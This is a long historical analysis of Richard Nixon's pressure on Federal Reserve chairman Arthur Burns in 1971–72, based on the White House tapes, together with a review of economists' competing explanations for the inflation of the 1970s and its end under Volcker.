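On 10 November Burns told Nixon by telephone that the Fed was cutting the discount rate that day. The quarter-point cut, to 4.75 percent, reversed July's increase. Burns said it should help Nixon in his coming meeting with Wright Patman, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House banking committee. Nixon wanted to argue against using the federal budget to stimulate the economy, and could now point to easier credit instead. Burns warned that a budget stimulus would push up interest rates and make lenders "more cautious."

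A small cut in the discount rate would have been normal under any chairman. The Fed usually kept the discount rate below the funds rate in those years, and the funds rate had fallen from 5.32 to 4.93 percent in the month before the call, which left the old discount rate of 5 percent above it. The timing does suggest that Nixon's pressure worked, since he had asked for easier money in person on 29 October and his stern letter about the money supply had reached Burns by early November. It was unusual, however, for Burns to present the cut to the president as help with a political argument.

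### December: putting the committee on notice

Burns and Nixon spoke again on 10 December, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 16-82*. Burns said that the discount rate was now down to 4.5 percent. "Good, good, good," Nixon replied. Burns explained that the Fed's announcement would give the usual reason, that the discount rate had to keep in line with the market, and would add that the cut was meant to further economic expansion.

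The usual reason for the cut was accurate. The funds rate stood at 4.59 percent and the discount rate had been 4.75 percent before the cut, so banks could already borrow from one another for less than the Fed was charging. For the same reason, the cut could not do much for the economy by itself. Burns told Nixon that he also wanted the cut to put the FOMC "on notice" that he wanted "more aggressive steps taken by that committee on next Tuesday." Nixon was delighted. He told Burns that he could lead the committee, as he always had, and added, "Just kick 'em in the rump a little."

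The tactic depended on the FOMC not setting the discount rate, which let Burns get a cut through the Board without first asking the five Reserve Bank presidents who voted on the committee. Once the Fed had announced a cut to encourage expansion, any member who opposed easing on Tuesday would have been arguing against a policy that was already public.

Burns sounded much more urgent than he had six weeks earlier. "Time is getting short," he said. "We want to get this economy going." He also asked Nixon to do something about the Pay Board, which ruled on wages, and the Cost of Living Council, which oversaw the controls. He thought they were holding back the recovery by restraining prices more tightly than wages, which squeezed business profits.

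Abrams asks why Burns had changed his mind. Unemployment had risen from 5.8 to 6.0 percent in a month, and Abrams suggests that this reminded Nixon of 1960. Shultz had probably also been passing on the president's wishes. With controls in place, Burns may have felt freer to worry about jobs, which would explain the change without any pressure.

The FOMC met on 14 December and voted unanimously for a more expansionary policy, but the memorandum of the meeting, which Abrams quotes, shows that some members were uneasy. George Clay, president of the Kansas City Reserve Bank, voted for the policy "reluctantly," and Governor J. L. Robertson did so with "considerable reluctance" and "serious doubts."

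The sharpest criticism came from Alfred Hayes, president of the New York Reserve Bank and vice chairman of the committee. He thought the state of the economy called for "great caution" about any further easing. He also objected that the discount rate cut had surprised him, and saw "a great deal to be said" for letting the members discuss it at the meeting before anyone acted. He was inclined to advise his own directors in New York to keep their present rate until the outlook was clearer. Hayes was objecting to what Burns had described to Nixon as the purpose of the cut, although nothing in the parts of the memorandum that Abrams quotes suggests Hayes knew about the call.

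By the time of the meeting, only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the new rate. Abrams concludes from this that doubts about easier money were widespread, but the number of banks is weaker evidence than the reluctance that Clay and Robertson stated. Burns told Nixon about the cut late on a Friday afternoon and the committee met the next Tuesday, so the other banks' directors had one full working day to act. The Board's rate increase in July also began with four banks.

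On 10 December Burns also told Nixon which way he meant to push the committee, information the public did not have. The Fed did not publish its account of the November and December decisions until 7 February 1972, in *Policy actions of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1972).

### Who would choose the next governors

Burns left Camp David in August believing that he could freely choose the next member of the Board, but Nixon took that choice back in December. Abrams does not discuss the meeting where this happened, but the archivists' log in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 640-3* shows that Nixon saw Burns in the Oval Office for 23 minutes on the morning of 22 December, with Shultz in the room.

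Nixon prepared for the meeting with Burns by discussing the appointments and the money supply with Haldeman and then with Shultz. His discussion with Shultz included an increase in the money supply, an agreement, and the FOMC. After Burns arrived, the conversation turned to a seat that would need filling in January and two candidates, Carl Thomsen of Texas and John Sheehan. John Connally, a former governor of Texas, also had views about the seat, and the archivists noted a possible conflict between him and Burns.

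Nixon compared the Fed to the Supreme Court. Warren Burger, whom he had made chief justice in 1969, gave his opinion on new justices but did not pick them, and Nixon wanted Burns to have a similar role in choosing Board members. The law allowed this, since the president makes the nominations. Burns had been free to choose members only as a favour, which Nixon could withdraw at any time. Sheehan joined the Board in January 1972.

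On Christmas Eve Nixon telephoned Shultz to ask whether they had pushed Burns on the money supply "about as far as we can turn it right now." He made clear that he meant "my influence on him." Shultz said Burns had reported that the committee had voted to increase the money supply, and had added, "And I'm on the line on that." Shultz saw no point in having pressed Burns further that week, because he was leaving for the Virgin Islands and would not be going back to his Board. He thought the discussion about appointments had been useful, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control." Nixon said he was not going to let Burns "name his people."

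Nixon told Shultz to follow the money supply and remind him if he needed to speak to Burns again. "Next time I'll just bring him in," he said. Shultz was sure they would "have to keep after him on it."

This call is the clearest evidence that the White House was managing Burns deliberately. Nixon wanted to know how much influence he had left, rather than to discuss economics, and Shultz linked the dispute over Board seats directly to that influence. The call also shows that Shultz knew the FOMC's vote more than six weeks before the Fed published it. However, the call contains only Shultz's account of Burns's promise. Shultz probably did not invent it, because the archivists listed "Burns's commitment" among the topics he and Nixon discussed after Burns left the room on 22 December.

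### 14 February 1972: the talk without Burns

Seven weeks later the White House had become suspicious again. On the morning of 14 February, Nixon met Shultz and Ehrlichman to prepare for a visit from Burns, according to the log published by the Nixon Library (2024). They discussed a memorandum that Shultz had sent to Burns and the two men's regular meetings. Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that the money supply drives inflation, had also been writing to Shultz, and the archivists noted a complaint about the Fed's "erratic direction" beside his name.

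Shultz said the money supply was "beginning to move" and claimed Burns recognised how much depended on a strong, expanding economy that year. Low interest rates at home gave investors a reason to leave their money in Europe, and a weak dollar would make it harder to return to some form of convertibility, the exchange of dollars for gold or other reserves, which Burns was pressing for at the time. Shultz dismissed these concerns. "So what?" he said. "Keep the money supply going up!"

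When Shultz reported that Burns was optimistic about the economy, Nixon called this "another defense he's building up for not raising the money supply." He complained that Burns was talking to "the Jewish press" and said, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some."

The figures do not support Nixon's suspicion. Since the call of 10 December, the funds rate had dropped by more than a point, to 3.43 percent. Over the previous two months, M1 had grown at an annual rate of 10 percent and M2 at 12.8 percent. Burns had given way in December and done what he told Nixon he would do, but Nixon was still angry with him and did not trust him much.

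Shultz also said that at a swearing-in, the Board's secretary, Robert Holland, had remarked that Frederic Malek, the White House aide who recruited appointees, would make a good governor. Burns "glowed," Shultz said, because he would be able to control Malek completely. Nixon, who had wanted a Board that would comply with him rather than with Burns, never nominated Malek.

### The talk with Burns and the meaning of April

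Burns came in at 10:07, five minutes after Shultz and Ehrlichman had left. Ehrlichman returned for the meeting but, according to Abrams, never spoke. Nixon did not repeat his threat of war. He said they had been through six months of "an awful dry spell" and he was afraid it might have done irreparable harm. He meant the second half of 1971, when M1 grew at a rate of only 4.6 percent. Burns told him it had not. Nixon reminded Burns that he had always spoken of the time lag, and then said, "I really don't care what you do in April." He worried that the period between February and April could hurt them in November.

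The remark makes sense only in light of the lag between a Fed decision and its effect on the economy. Easing in mid-February had almost nine months to affect hiring before the election on 7 November, while easing in mid-April had less than seven. Nixon apparently thought seven months was too short to make a difference. If so, the Fed could neither help nor hurt him from April onward, because the effects would arrive after the election, and he was telling Burns when he would lose interest in monetary policy.

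The recording breaks up before and after the words "that can hurt us," so Nixon's general meaning is clearer than his exact request. The Fed's later decisions fit that general meaning. The funds rate had risen from 3.43 percent to 4.49 percent by July and to 5.06 percent by November. But the economy was also growing fast, by 7.7 percent in 1972 on Abrams's figures, and unemployment was falling. A chairman who was not Nixon's friend would probably have raised rates too. The winter's easing is much stronger evidence that politics shaped policy than the tightening that followed.

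Burns tried to calm Nixon with evidence that a shortage of money was not the problem. Banks were "just loaded down looking for customers," he said, and Friedman's latest paper had found M2 more important than M1. Nixon replied only "Hmm." Measured by M2, Fed policy had been very loose all along, and Abrams thinks the White House might have pressed Burns less if it had followed M2. The M2 argument also suited Burns, who needed to show that he had kept his word.

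Abrams reports only the part of the meeting that dealt with money. The Nixon Library's log lists many other topics, which show how widely the chairman of an independent central bank advised the president in an election year. They discussed paying government contractors in advance to get money into the economy, and how to get workers to correct their tax forms, because employers were now withholding too much from their pay. The archivists labeled some transfers of spending "Burns's plan". Burns also proposed weekly White House dinners for business people, and the effect on the campaign came up. He had warned Nixon in November against stimulating the economy through the budget, but by February he was apparently helping him do it.

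Nixon and Burns also discussed Governor Andrew Brimmer, whom President Johnson had appointed as the first Black member of the Board. Shultz had told Nixon that morning that Burns "would like to get" Brimmer off the Board. The for-cause rule protected Brimmer from dismissal over policy, so Nixon and Burns talked about offering him another job, as they had on 29 October. The log mentions the St. Lawrence Seaway, the Panama Canal and an ambassadorship, perhaps in Sweden, and shows that they discussed his race while weighing where to send him. The chairman of the Fed was helping the president try to persuade a governor to leave. Brimmer stayed until 1974.

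The other colleague was Hayes, who had objected in December. His name appears under a heading about New York, shortly before "Possible disciplinary action." An unidentified person is listed between the two entries, so the action may have concerned someone else, and the list of topics does not show who suggested it. A threat to discipline Hayes would have been credible, because the Board could dismiss a Reserve Bank president. He kept his post until 1975.

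### The campaign months

Burns kept meeting with Nixon as the election approached. On 7 September 1972 he met Nixon, Shultz and Ehrlichman in the Oval Office. The log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 772, Conversation 15 (772-015b)* lists a tax increase and the campaign of George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, among the topics. On 9 October Burns joined the president's economic advisers for a longer meeting that opened with photographers in the room. The Foundation's log of that meeting lists the election, plans for afterwards, and the future of the wage and price controls.

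Nixon and Burns's last recorded private conversation before the election, on 29 September 1972, lasted less than twelve minutes. Burns had come from a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, where foreign officials had praised the American economy. "We are the hope of the world," he told Nixon. They planned travel for after the election, which both expected Nixon to win. Abrams writes that monetary policy did not come up, and he considers this important because unemployment was down to 5.3 percent and Nixon no longer needed anything from the Fed.

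The archivists' log, in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 788, Conversation 5 (788-005)*, gives a different account. It lists discount rates, "Bank directors," "Control of rates," "Timing" and the effect on the stock market, followed by the money supply and interest rates. The directors were probably those of the Reserve Banks, who had the right to propose changes in the discount rate. By that autumn the funds rate was rising above the discount rate, which is when directors would normally ask for an increase, and the Fed made none before 7 November. If Burns was telling Nixon when the increase would come, this was one of their most significant conversations. But the headings don't show whether he was, and he may only have been explaining how the system worked.

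### What Nixon knew about the risks

The tapes leave little doubt that Nixon wanted faster money growth before the election. In *The Political Business Cycle*, Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012) report new evidence from the tapes that Nixon manipulated Burns and the Fed into creating a boom for the election. They conclude that he knowingly accepted longer-term harm to the economy in exchange for a short-term political benefit. In an earlier working paper, *The Political Economy of Wage and Price Controls*, they make the same charge about his use of the federal budget.

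Abrams and Butkiewicz describe a president who expected easy money to cause inflation and arranged for the inflation to come after the election. This matters for how one judges Nixon, because if he had believed that easy money would create jobs without inflation, he would have been making a common mistake. Economists at the time saw 6 percent unemployment as a sign that the economy had plenty of room to grow.

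The conversations of 1971 and 1972 support part of this. Nixon understood the lag, since he had discussed it with Burns in March 1971 and built his April remark around it. He also said in private that controls would not work, while relying on them to hold prices down during the campaign. This suggests he knew inflation could return once the controls ended. But the April remark is about jobs in November and does not mention prices afterwards. Understanding the lag does not show that he knew how much inflation would follow, and nobody in the talks that Abrams transcribed put a number on it.

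### What the recorders missed

The published transcripts are less certain than they look. In the Christmas Eve call, Abrams has Nixon tell Shultz to "watch it and remind me," and then promise to talk to Burns again if necessary. Malone and Childs, who broadcast the same call, run the two sentences together, so that Nixon asks Shultz to remind him if he has to talk to Burns again. The difference is small, but this call was on a clear telephone line. The Oval Office recordings, the source of Abrams's most quoted lines from October and February, have whole phrases missing. The archivists' logs also contain mistakes, such as the Miller Center's entry for the call of 10 December 1971, which gives the year as 1987.

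Archivists have also withdrawn some passages as personal, including two, of 36 and 13 seconds, from the part of the 22 December meeting that Burns attended. Nixon knew he was being taped, though Abrams thinks he spoke as if he had forgotten.

A bigger gap is what happened away from the microphones. Shultz met Burns regularly in the winter of 1971–72 and sent him at least one memorandum, but the tapes contain only what Shultz chose to tell Nixon about these contacts. Shultz had an interest in sounding effective, so he may have exaggerated how far Burns agreed with him. Burns's private journals cover some of the contacts, and the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists Shultz, Connally, Ehrlichman and Haldeman among the people he wrote about. But Burns wrote irregularly and did not always record his own promises.

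## 1973 to 1979: the inflation that followed and its causes

Nixon won re-election on 7 November 1972. Consumer prices rose by only 3.3 percent that year, but by 6.2 percent in 1973 and 11.1 percent in 1974. Economists disagree about the causes, and so about how much of the inflation to attribute to Nixon's pressure on Burns. Abrams blames the stimulus before the election and writes that the economy took nearly a decade to recover from it. Others blame bad harvests and the oil producers.

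### The record from 1969 to 1980

The inflation figures below come from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913*, which reproduces the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index (CPI). Each figure is the percentage change in the average price level from the previous calendar year. The funds rate and the unemployment rate are yearly averages, in percent, from the official series of the Fed and the Bureau respectively.

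| Year | CPI inflation | Federal funds rate | Unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 3.5 | Martin's last full year; recession begins in December |
| 1970 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 | Burns takes over; recession ends in November |
| 1971 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 | Price freeze and end of the gold link in August |
| 1972 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Controls all year; Nixon re-elected |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 | Controls loosened; oil price jumps from October; recession begins in November |
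| 1974 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 5.6 | Last controls end in April; Nixon resigns in August |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 | Recession ends in March |
| 1976 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 7.7 | Gerald Ford loses to Jimmy Carter |
| 1977 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | Burns's last full year |
| 1978 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 6.1 | G. William Miller replaces Burns in March |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 5.8 | Second oil price jump; Paul Volcker replaces Miller in August |
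| 1980 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | Short recession; Carter loses to Ronald Reagan |

Other published figures differ. Abrams gives 9.6 percent for 1973, 11.8 for 1974 and 6.7 for 1975, and Timiraos, in Mint, gives over 12 for 1974. Both seem to measure the change in prices from the start of each year to its end. This method reflects changes in inflation sooner, so its figures are higher than yearly averages when inflation is rising and lower when it is falling.

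In the severe recession from late 1973 to early 1975, output shrank at a yearly rate of 1.8 percent, according to Barsky and Kilian's *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (2002). Unemployment averaged 8.5 percent in 1975. Economists call the combination of high inflation and a stagnant or shrinking economy stagflation. Credit remained cheap, as the table shows, with the funds rate below inflation in every year from 1974 to 1977. A bank that borrowed at that rate repaid less in real value than it had received.

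### Why the inflation came after the vote

In a simple numerical example of the political business cycle, inflation rises from one year to the next by half a percentage point for each point that unemployment is below 5 percent, and falls by half a point for each point it is above. At 5 percent, the normal rate, inflation stays the same. Each year starts from the previous year's inflation because firms and unions that have just seen prices rise by 3 percent will usually allow for another 3 percent when they set prices and wages. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates from American data.

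| Year | Central bank | Unemployment | Change in inflation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts rates in the autumn | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (election) | Keeps rates low until the vote | 4 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Raises rates, with no effect yet | 3 | +1.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Waits | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Keeps rates high | 7 | –1.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 (election) | Begins to relax | 6 | –0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Returns to normal | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |

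In year 2, when people vote, unemployment is down a full point and inflation is up only half a point. Inflation rises more in year 3 because the rate cuts are still creating jobs after the central bank has changed course. In year 4 unemployment is back at its normal rate, but inflation stays at 4.5 percent because everyone now expects 4.5 percent and sets prices accordingly.

Getting inflation back to 3 percent requires unemployment above 5 percent. The boom kept unemployment one point below normal for one year and two points below for another, and undoing it takes a year at two points above normal and then a year at one point above. In a workforce of 90 million, about the size of the American one in 1973, the extra unemployment equals 2.7 million people out of work for a year each. The president who ordered the boom benefits in year 2, and the extra unemployment comes in years 5 and 6. A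 president in his second term by then, as Nixon would have been, can't run again.

The example explains the timing of the 1970s inflation much better than its size. Inflation rose by 7.8 points between 1972 and 1974. Under the rule, that would have required unemployment of about minus 3 percent in both 1973 and 1974. Unemployment was 4.9 and 5.6 percent, and at those rates the rule gives almost no change in inflation. Half a point for each point of unemployment may be too little, and 5 percent may be the wrong normal rate. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* describes one school of economists who think the Fed's staff kept putting the normal rate too low and therefore saw spare capacity that was not there. But even with a normal rate of 6 percent, the rule adds less than one point over the two years, so something besides an ordinary boom must have pushed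 up prices.

### Inherited inflation and the effect of controls

Inflation had already risen from 1.6 percent in 1965 to 5.5 percent in 1969, before Burns arrived. Barsky and Kilian attribute this to the Fed giving more weight to high employment and less to stable prices in the late 1960s. They think the public had begun to expect inflation by the end of the decade, which made it harder to stop. In the example above, this is the difference between starting from 3 percent and starting from 5 or 6.

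Wage and price controls then hid some of the inflation. They did not reduce the spending that was pushing prices up, so firms raised prices sharply as the government loosened the controls during 1973 and ended the last of them in April 1974. Barsky and Kilian accept that the published figures therefore understate inflation in 1973 and overstate it in 1974.

One way to avoid the distortion is to average inflation over the whole period. On the Minneapolis Fed's index, prices rose from 38.8 in 1970 to 49.3 in 1974, an average of 6.2 percent a year, compared with 5.8 percent in 1970 itself. By this measure, the jump in inflation from 3.3 to 11.1 percent was largely prices catching up. But the comparison makes the Fed's record look better than it was. Unemployment rose by more than two points between 1969 and 1971, which should have lowered inflation over the following years, yet inflation did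 not fall over the four years as a whole.

Economists disagree about whether to count the end of controls as a separate cause. Alan Blinder, the best-known defender of the view that supply shocks caused the inflation, lists it along with food and oil. He and Jeremy Rudd restated the case at a conference in 2008, and *Discussion of "The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited"*, in the volume edited by Bordo and Orphanides (2013), summarizes the debate. Matthew Shapiro was puzzled that they treated the end of controls as a supply shock, and Christina Romer called it "just a lagged demand shock." Blinder conceded that it was not really a supply shock but said he had found no evidence that it was delayed demand either.

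Who is right matters less for Nixon's share of the blame. If the controls were holding back the effects of easy money, the burst of inflation in 1974 resulted from the boom of 1972. If the controls themselves did the damage, by creating shortages and discouraging investment, they were still Nixon's decision, and Burns, who had campaigned for a milder version, shares some of the responsibility.

### Food, oil and bad luck

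In 1979 Blinder wrote that the inflation of 1973 and 1974 was not a "monetary phenomenon." He blamed what he called special factors, beginning with food. Paul McCracken, Nixon's former chief economist, wrote in *Towards Full Employment and Price Stability* (1978) that grain prices rose at a yearly rate of 112 percent in the second half of 1972 and by another 81 percent in 1973, after droughts and the disappearance of anchovies used for animal feed. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the oil-exporting countries raised the price of crude roughly fourfold. McCracken was not a neutral witness, since he had pressed Nixon for faster money growth in 1970. Even so, he wrote that demand had already exceeded what the industrial economies could produce when the shocks came.

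A jump in the price of food or oil raises the price index once. Inflation is high while the increase works its way through to shops and fuel bills, then falls back unless wages follow. This explains why inflation came down so fast, which is hard to account for with money alone. It fell by 5.4 points between 1974 and 1976, while the rule in the example, given unemployment of 8.5 and 7.7 percent, would produce a fall of about 3 points. The rest looks like food and oil shocks fading and prices finishing their adjustment to the end of controls.

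The account also fits the timing of inflation, which peaked in 1974 and again in 1980, each time close to a jump in oil prices. Blinder told the conference that the two peaks were largely bad luck, though better monetary policy might have made them less steep. Rudd added that the Fed had not simply printed money to cover the first shock, since the money supply had grown more slowly than prices and a deep recession had followed. He accepted that a surge in world demand in 1972 and 1973 might have started the rise in raw material prices, but he thought shortages, panic buying and years of low investment under the controls had made it far worse.

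Andrew Levin was uncomfortable with blaming the inflation on bad luck because Germany and Japan faced the same oil shock in 1979 but had a smaller and shorter rise in inflation. Blinder answered that wage bargaining worked differently there, and that the United States, where each firm settled pay for itself, could not have copied Germany's central negotiations. Another answer is that Germans and Japanese trusted their central banks more. *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* explains that when the public believes a central bank will keep prices stable, more expensive oil raises prices but does not start lasting inflation. Levin's comparison concerns 1979, so it doesn't settle what happened in 1973.

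### The case for easy money

Barsky and Kilian argue that the Fed's policy could have produced most of the stagflation, and that the boom it contributed to helped push up the price of oil. They note that in statistical studies of American data, output peaks one to two years after an easing, and inflation peaks roughly a year after output does. Between the two peaks the economy weakens while inflation is still rising, so stagflation can appear without a supply shock.

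Barsky and Kilian explain the delay with a simple model that has two kinds of firm. "Sleepy" firms haven't noticed that policy has changed and keep raising prices at last period's rate, while "awake" firms set prices according to how far demand is running ahead of capacity. Firms wake up slowly, with a little under half awake after two years. Barsky and Kilian then raise yearly money growth by 4 percentage points at the beginning of 1971 and let the central bank tighten gently once inflation gets too high. In the model, output peaks around the end of 1972 and inflation in the spring of 1974. Inflation averages 5.1 percent up to the autumn of 1973 and 10.4 percent in the recession, compared with actual figures of 4.9 and 9.6 percent.

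The model fits the data closely, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Barsky and Kilian chose how quickly firms notice the change in monetary policy to give the model its best chance of matching the timing of 1971 to 1975, and they call their choice of starting date somewhat arbitrary. The model also has no price controls, although the actual economy did. The exercise does show that easy money could have caused an inflation of this size and shape, which Blinder had doubted.

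The prices of other raw materials are better evidence. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, before the oil producers acted, and by early 1974 it was nearly four times its starting level. Lumber and wood pulp almost doubled in price between 1971 and 1974. Barsky and Kilian know of no supply failure that would account for these increases, and they left food out of their index because harvests really had been poor. They suggest that oil prices lagged because companies bought most oil on long contracts at fixed prices. At the conference, William Poole made the related point that when there is too much spending, prices rise first where producers can't quickly expand supply, as with food and energy, so a surge that begins there may still result from demand.

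They also compare the CPI, which includes imported oil, with the GDP deflator, which covers only domestic production. Of the five big swings in oil prices between 1973 and 2000, only those of 1973–74 and 1979–80 came with a large change in the deflator. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, consumer prices fell sharply but the deflator barely slowed. Higher oil prices alone therefore seem to raise consumer prices for a while without producing general inflation. The two exceptions both came after a period of fast money growth.

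Edward Nelson agreed at the conference that the Fed had not accommodated the oil shocks when they came, but said it had "preaccommodated" them. Normally, when households must pay more for petrol, they have less to spend on other things, and sellers of those things have to hold back their prices. That restraint disappears if total spending is already growing fast. Nelson challenged Blinder and Rudd to plot M2 against inflation two years later, which would put the very fast M2 growth of 1971 beside the inflation of 1973. Rudd thought the point was valid but replied that Blinder had looked for a statistical link between the money supply and inflation and found none.

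Before August 1971, the Fed risked losing the country's gold if it created too many dollars, and Barsky and Kilian think this threat restrained monetary policy until Nixon closed the gold window that month. Until 1973, other governments still tried to keep their exchange rates steady by buying dollars with newly created money of their own, which spread the American monetary expansion abroad and helped drive up world commodity prices. The United States devalued the dollar in December 1971 and again in February 1973, which made imports more expensive for Americans.

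The evidence suggests that money growth and demand raised the underlying rate of inflation, and that poor harvests, higher oil prices and the end of price controls pushed the 1974 peak much higher. Romer told the conference that, of the expansions in the period, the one under Burns came closest to being the Fed's own choice. Economists have not agreed on how much each cause contributed to the 11.1 percent inflation of 1974.

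### Burns without Nixon

The Fed did fight the first wave of inflation. Barsky and Kilian date the tightening to early 1973, months before the war in the Middle East, and consumer confidence and the index of leading indicators turned down around the same time. The funds rate averaged 10.5 percent in 1974. The recession needed to undo the boom, year 5 in the example, had arrived, and higher oil prices made it worse.

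The Fed then eased before it had brought inflation under control. Timiraos writes that it "lost its nerve." An index of Fed policy that Barsky and Kilian reproduce shows strong easing from late 1974 into 1977. The funds rate fell to an average of 5.0 percent in 1976. Inflation dropped to 5.7 percent that year but was rising again in 1977.

After Nixon resigned in August 1974, Burns stayed on as chairman under Gerald Ford and then Jimmy Carter, and he again failed to contain inflation. If Nixon's pressure had been the only cause of his failure in 1972, Burns would probably have done better once it was gone. A simpler explanation is that something else, present under all three presidents, made Burns and his colleagues unwilling to keep monetary policy tight.

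Barsky and Kilian argue that the Fed did not learn from the first inflation because it blamed at least part of it on oil and other special factors, and that it had no political support for the unemployment that ending inflation would cause. Almost any central bank would have cut rates at some point in 1975, when unemployment averaged 8.5 percent, the highest yearly figure since before the Second World War. The Fed's mistake was to keep rates so low for so long.

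Nelson attributes the inflation mainly to policymakers' ideas. In *How Did It Happen?* (2022), he argues that policymakers in the United States and Britain wrongly believed that restraining demand was neither effective against inflation nor necessary. Burns's speeches on wages fit that description. In *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (2005), Nelson proposes that any explanation should also work for other countries. He applies this test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a separate 2005 article, using newspapers and officials' statements to argue that all three governments had relied on non-monetary measures to control inflation. Nixon had no power over central bankers in Australia or New Zealand, yet they made similar errors, and both countries still had high inflation in the mid-1980s.

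These comparisons weaken the case against Nixon but don't clear him. The fixed exchange rates had spread some US inflation abroad, so foreign inflation isn't fully independent evidence. The second easing began with inflation far above its 1972 level, and a public that had lived through 11 percent was quicker to expect more. Whatever part of the first wave Nixon caused therefore left Ford and Carter with a worse starting point. The White House taping system was gone by July 1973, so there is no comparable record of what his successors said to Burns in private.

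Burns later described the second wave of inflation in a lecture on the falling dollar. A summary of Burns (1979), *The Dollar and the International Monetary System*, lists the more than 40 billion dollars that central banks had spent supporting the currency since early 1977, but puts the greatest weight on American inflation, which rose from 5 percent in 1976 to over 9 percent by September 1978. Burns had been chairman for more than half of that period. With a lag of two to three years between easing and peak inflation, the low interest rates of 1976 and 1977 were still affecting prices after he left.

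At the end of 1977 Carter nominated Miller as chairman instead of giving Burns another term. Miller was a businessman who Carter thought would cooperate with the administration. He assumed his colleagues would follow him, but at one of his first meetings he opposed a rate increase and was outvoted. Timiraos writes that this destroyed confidence in his leadership. "He thought he could tell us what to do," recalled Nancy Teeters, a governor at the time. After 17 months Carter moved him to the Treasury. Miller's willingness to help the president was of little use to Carter without a majority on the committee, and inflation still reached 11.3 percent in 1979.

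### "The Anguish of Central Banking"

On 30 September 1979, a year and a half after leaving the Fed, Burns gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture in Belgrade, titled "The Anguish of Central Banking." Brookings' *New Challenges for Central Bankers* quotes the passage that gave the lecture its title, in which Burns said that central bankers abhorred inflation and had powerful weapons against it, yet had "failed so utterly in this mission in recent years."

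The Mises Institute's *The Anguish of Central Banking* (2005) quotes Burns as saying that the Fed "had the power to abort the inflation" at the start or at any later point. He said it had not done so because it shared the political outlook of the time. Voters and Congress wanted the government to keep people in work and to meet a growing list of needs. A central bank that created enough unemployment to end inflation would have been defying them, so in practice the Fed could only "undernourish" inflation.

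Burns did not expect inflation to ease soon. He said it would continue until "new currents of political thought" made the necessary measures possible. Selgin, in *The futility of central banking*, reads this as an admission that the Fed was incapable of its most basic task for lack of will.

The lecture is useful evidence, but Burns was also defending himself. By blaming the spirit of the age, he spreads responsibility over a whole generation of politicians and voters and leaves little room for what Nixon asked of him in the winter of 1971. Still, the years after 1974 support his account, since the Fed went wrong again after Nixon had left office. If Burns believed that the public would never accept high unemployment, he would also have found it easy to agree with a president who was telling him so.

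### What it cost to stop

Volcker took over in August 1979. On 6 October, six days after the lecture in Belgrade, the Fed announced that it would control the growth of bank reserves and let interest rates rise as high as necessary to do so. The funds rate averaged more than 16 percent in 1981. A short recession occurred in 1980, and a longer one lasted from the summer of 1981 to the end of 1982, when unemployment reached 10.8 percent, the highest since the 1930s. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983.

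That is a fall of 10.3 points. Unemployment averaged 7.6, 9.7 and 9.6 percent over the three years from 1981, and under the rule in the example, those rates would lower inflation by about 6 points. Cheaper oil probably explains some of the rest. Firms and unions may also have come to expect lower inflation, and so settled for smaller price and wage increases, once they saw that the Fed was serious about lowering it. Barsky and Kilian think expectations were slow to adjust even then.

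Rudd told the conference that the country had come close to a depression in the early 1980s, and that the improvement under Volcker had come with great economic harm. Nixon was not responsible for all of that harm, since inflation was already 5.5 percent in the year he took office and the second wave began after he left. But Volcker needed a political climate that Burns had not had, and Barsky and Kilian argue that only double-digit inflation could have created it. The 1980 recession contributed to the election defeat of Carter, who had appointed Volcker.

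## Did Burns yield or agree? The evidence since 1974

Burns never said that he had eased monetary policy to please Nixon. In his Belgrade lecture he blamed the political outlook of the time, and his diary, which became public in 2008, contains no admission. So economists have had to infer his motives from his decisions and what he told other people. According to Uneasy Money's *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s* (2019), most accounts portray him as Nixon's accomplice, but some describe him as willing and others as reluctant and even browbeaten.

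Many writers think that Burns yielded to Nixon, allowing monetary policy that he knew was becoming too loose. The political scientist Edward Tufte described the pressure on him in *Political Control of the Economy* (1978). Abrams thinks the easing is hard to explain without that pressure, and Allan Meltzer, in his history of the Fed (2009), stresses how little independence the Fed had under Nixon. Weise (2012), in *Political Pressures on Monetary Policy during the US Great Inflation*, blames politics more broadly, including pressure from Congress.

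Other economists think Burns believed in what he was doing. Bradford DeLong (1997), Robert Hetzel of the Richmond Fed, in *Arthur Burns and Inflation* (1998), and Christina and David Romer, in *Choosing the Federal Reserve Chair* (2004), argue that he acted on a mistaken theory. He thought that union power and other cost pressures drove inflation, and that tight money would destroy jobs without curing it. On this view, he would have eased monetary policy for any president.

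Loyalty may also have shaped Burns's judgement. Nixon chose a man who was likely to agree with him, and Burns's affection for Nixon made his doubts easier to set aside. Burns could have been sincere even if he would have reached a different conclusion under a president he did not know.

| Explanation | What Burns thought of easier money in late 1971 | When his policy should have changed | What he should have done under a president he owed nothing |
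|---|---|---|---|
| He yielded | Too risky | When Nixon pressed him, and again when Nixon stopped | Kept money tighter |
| He believed in it | Right for the economy | When the figures for jobs, prices or money changed | The same |
| Loyalty shaped his judgement | Right, though he had not looked hard for objections | When the figures gave him a respectable reason to do what Nixon wanted | Asked for stronger reasons before easing |

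### The Fortune story

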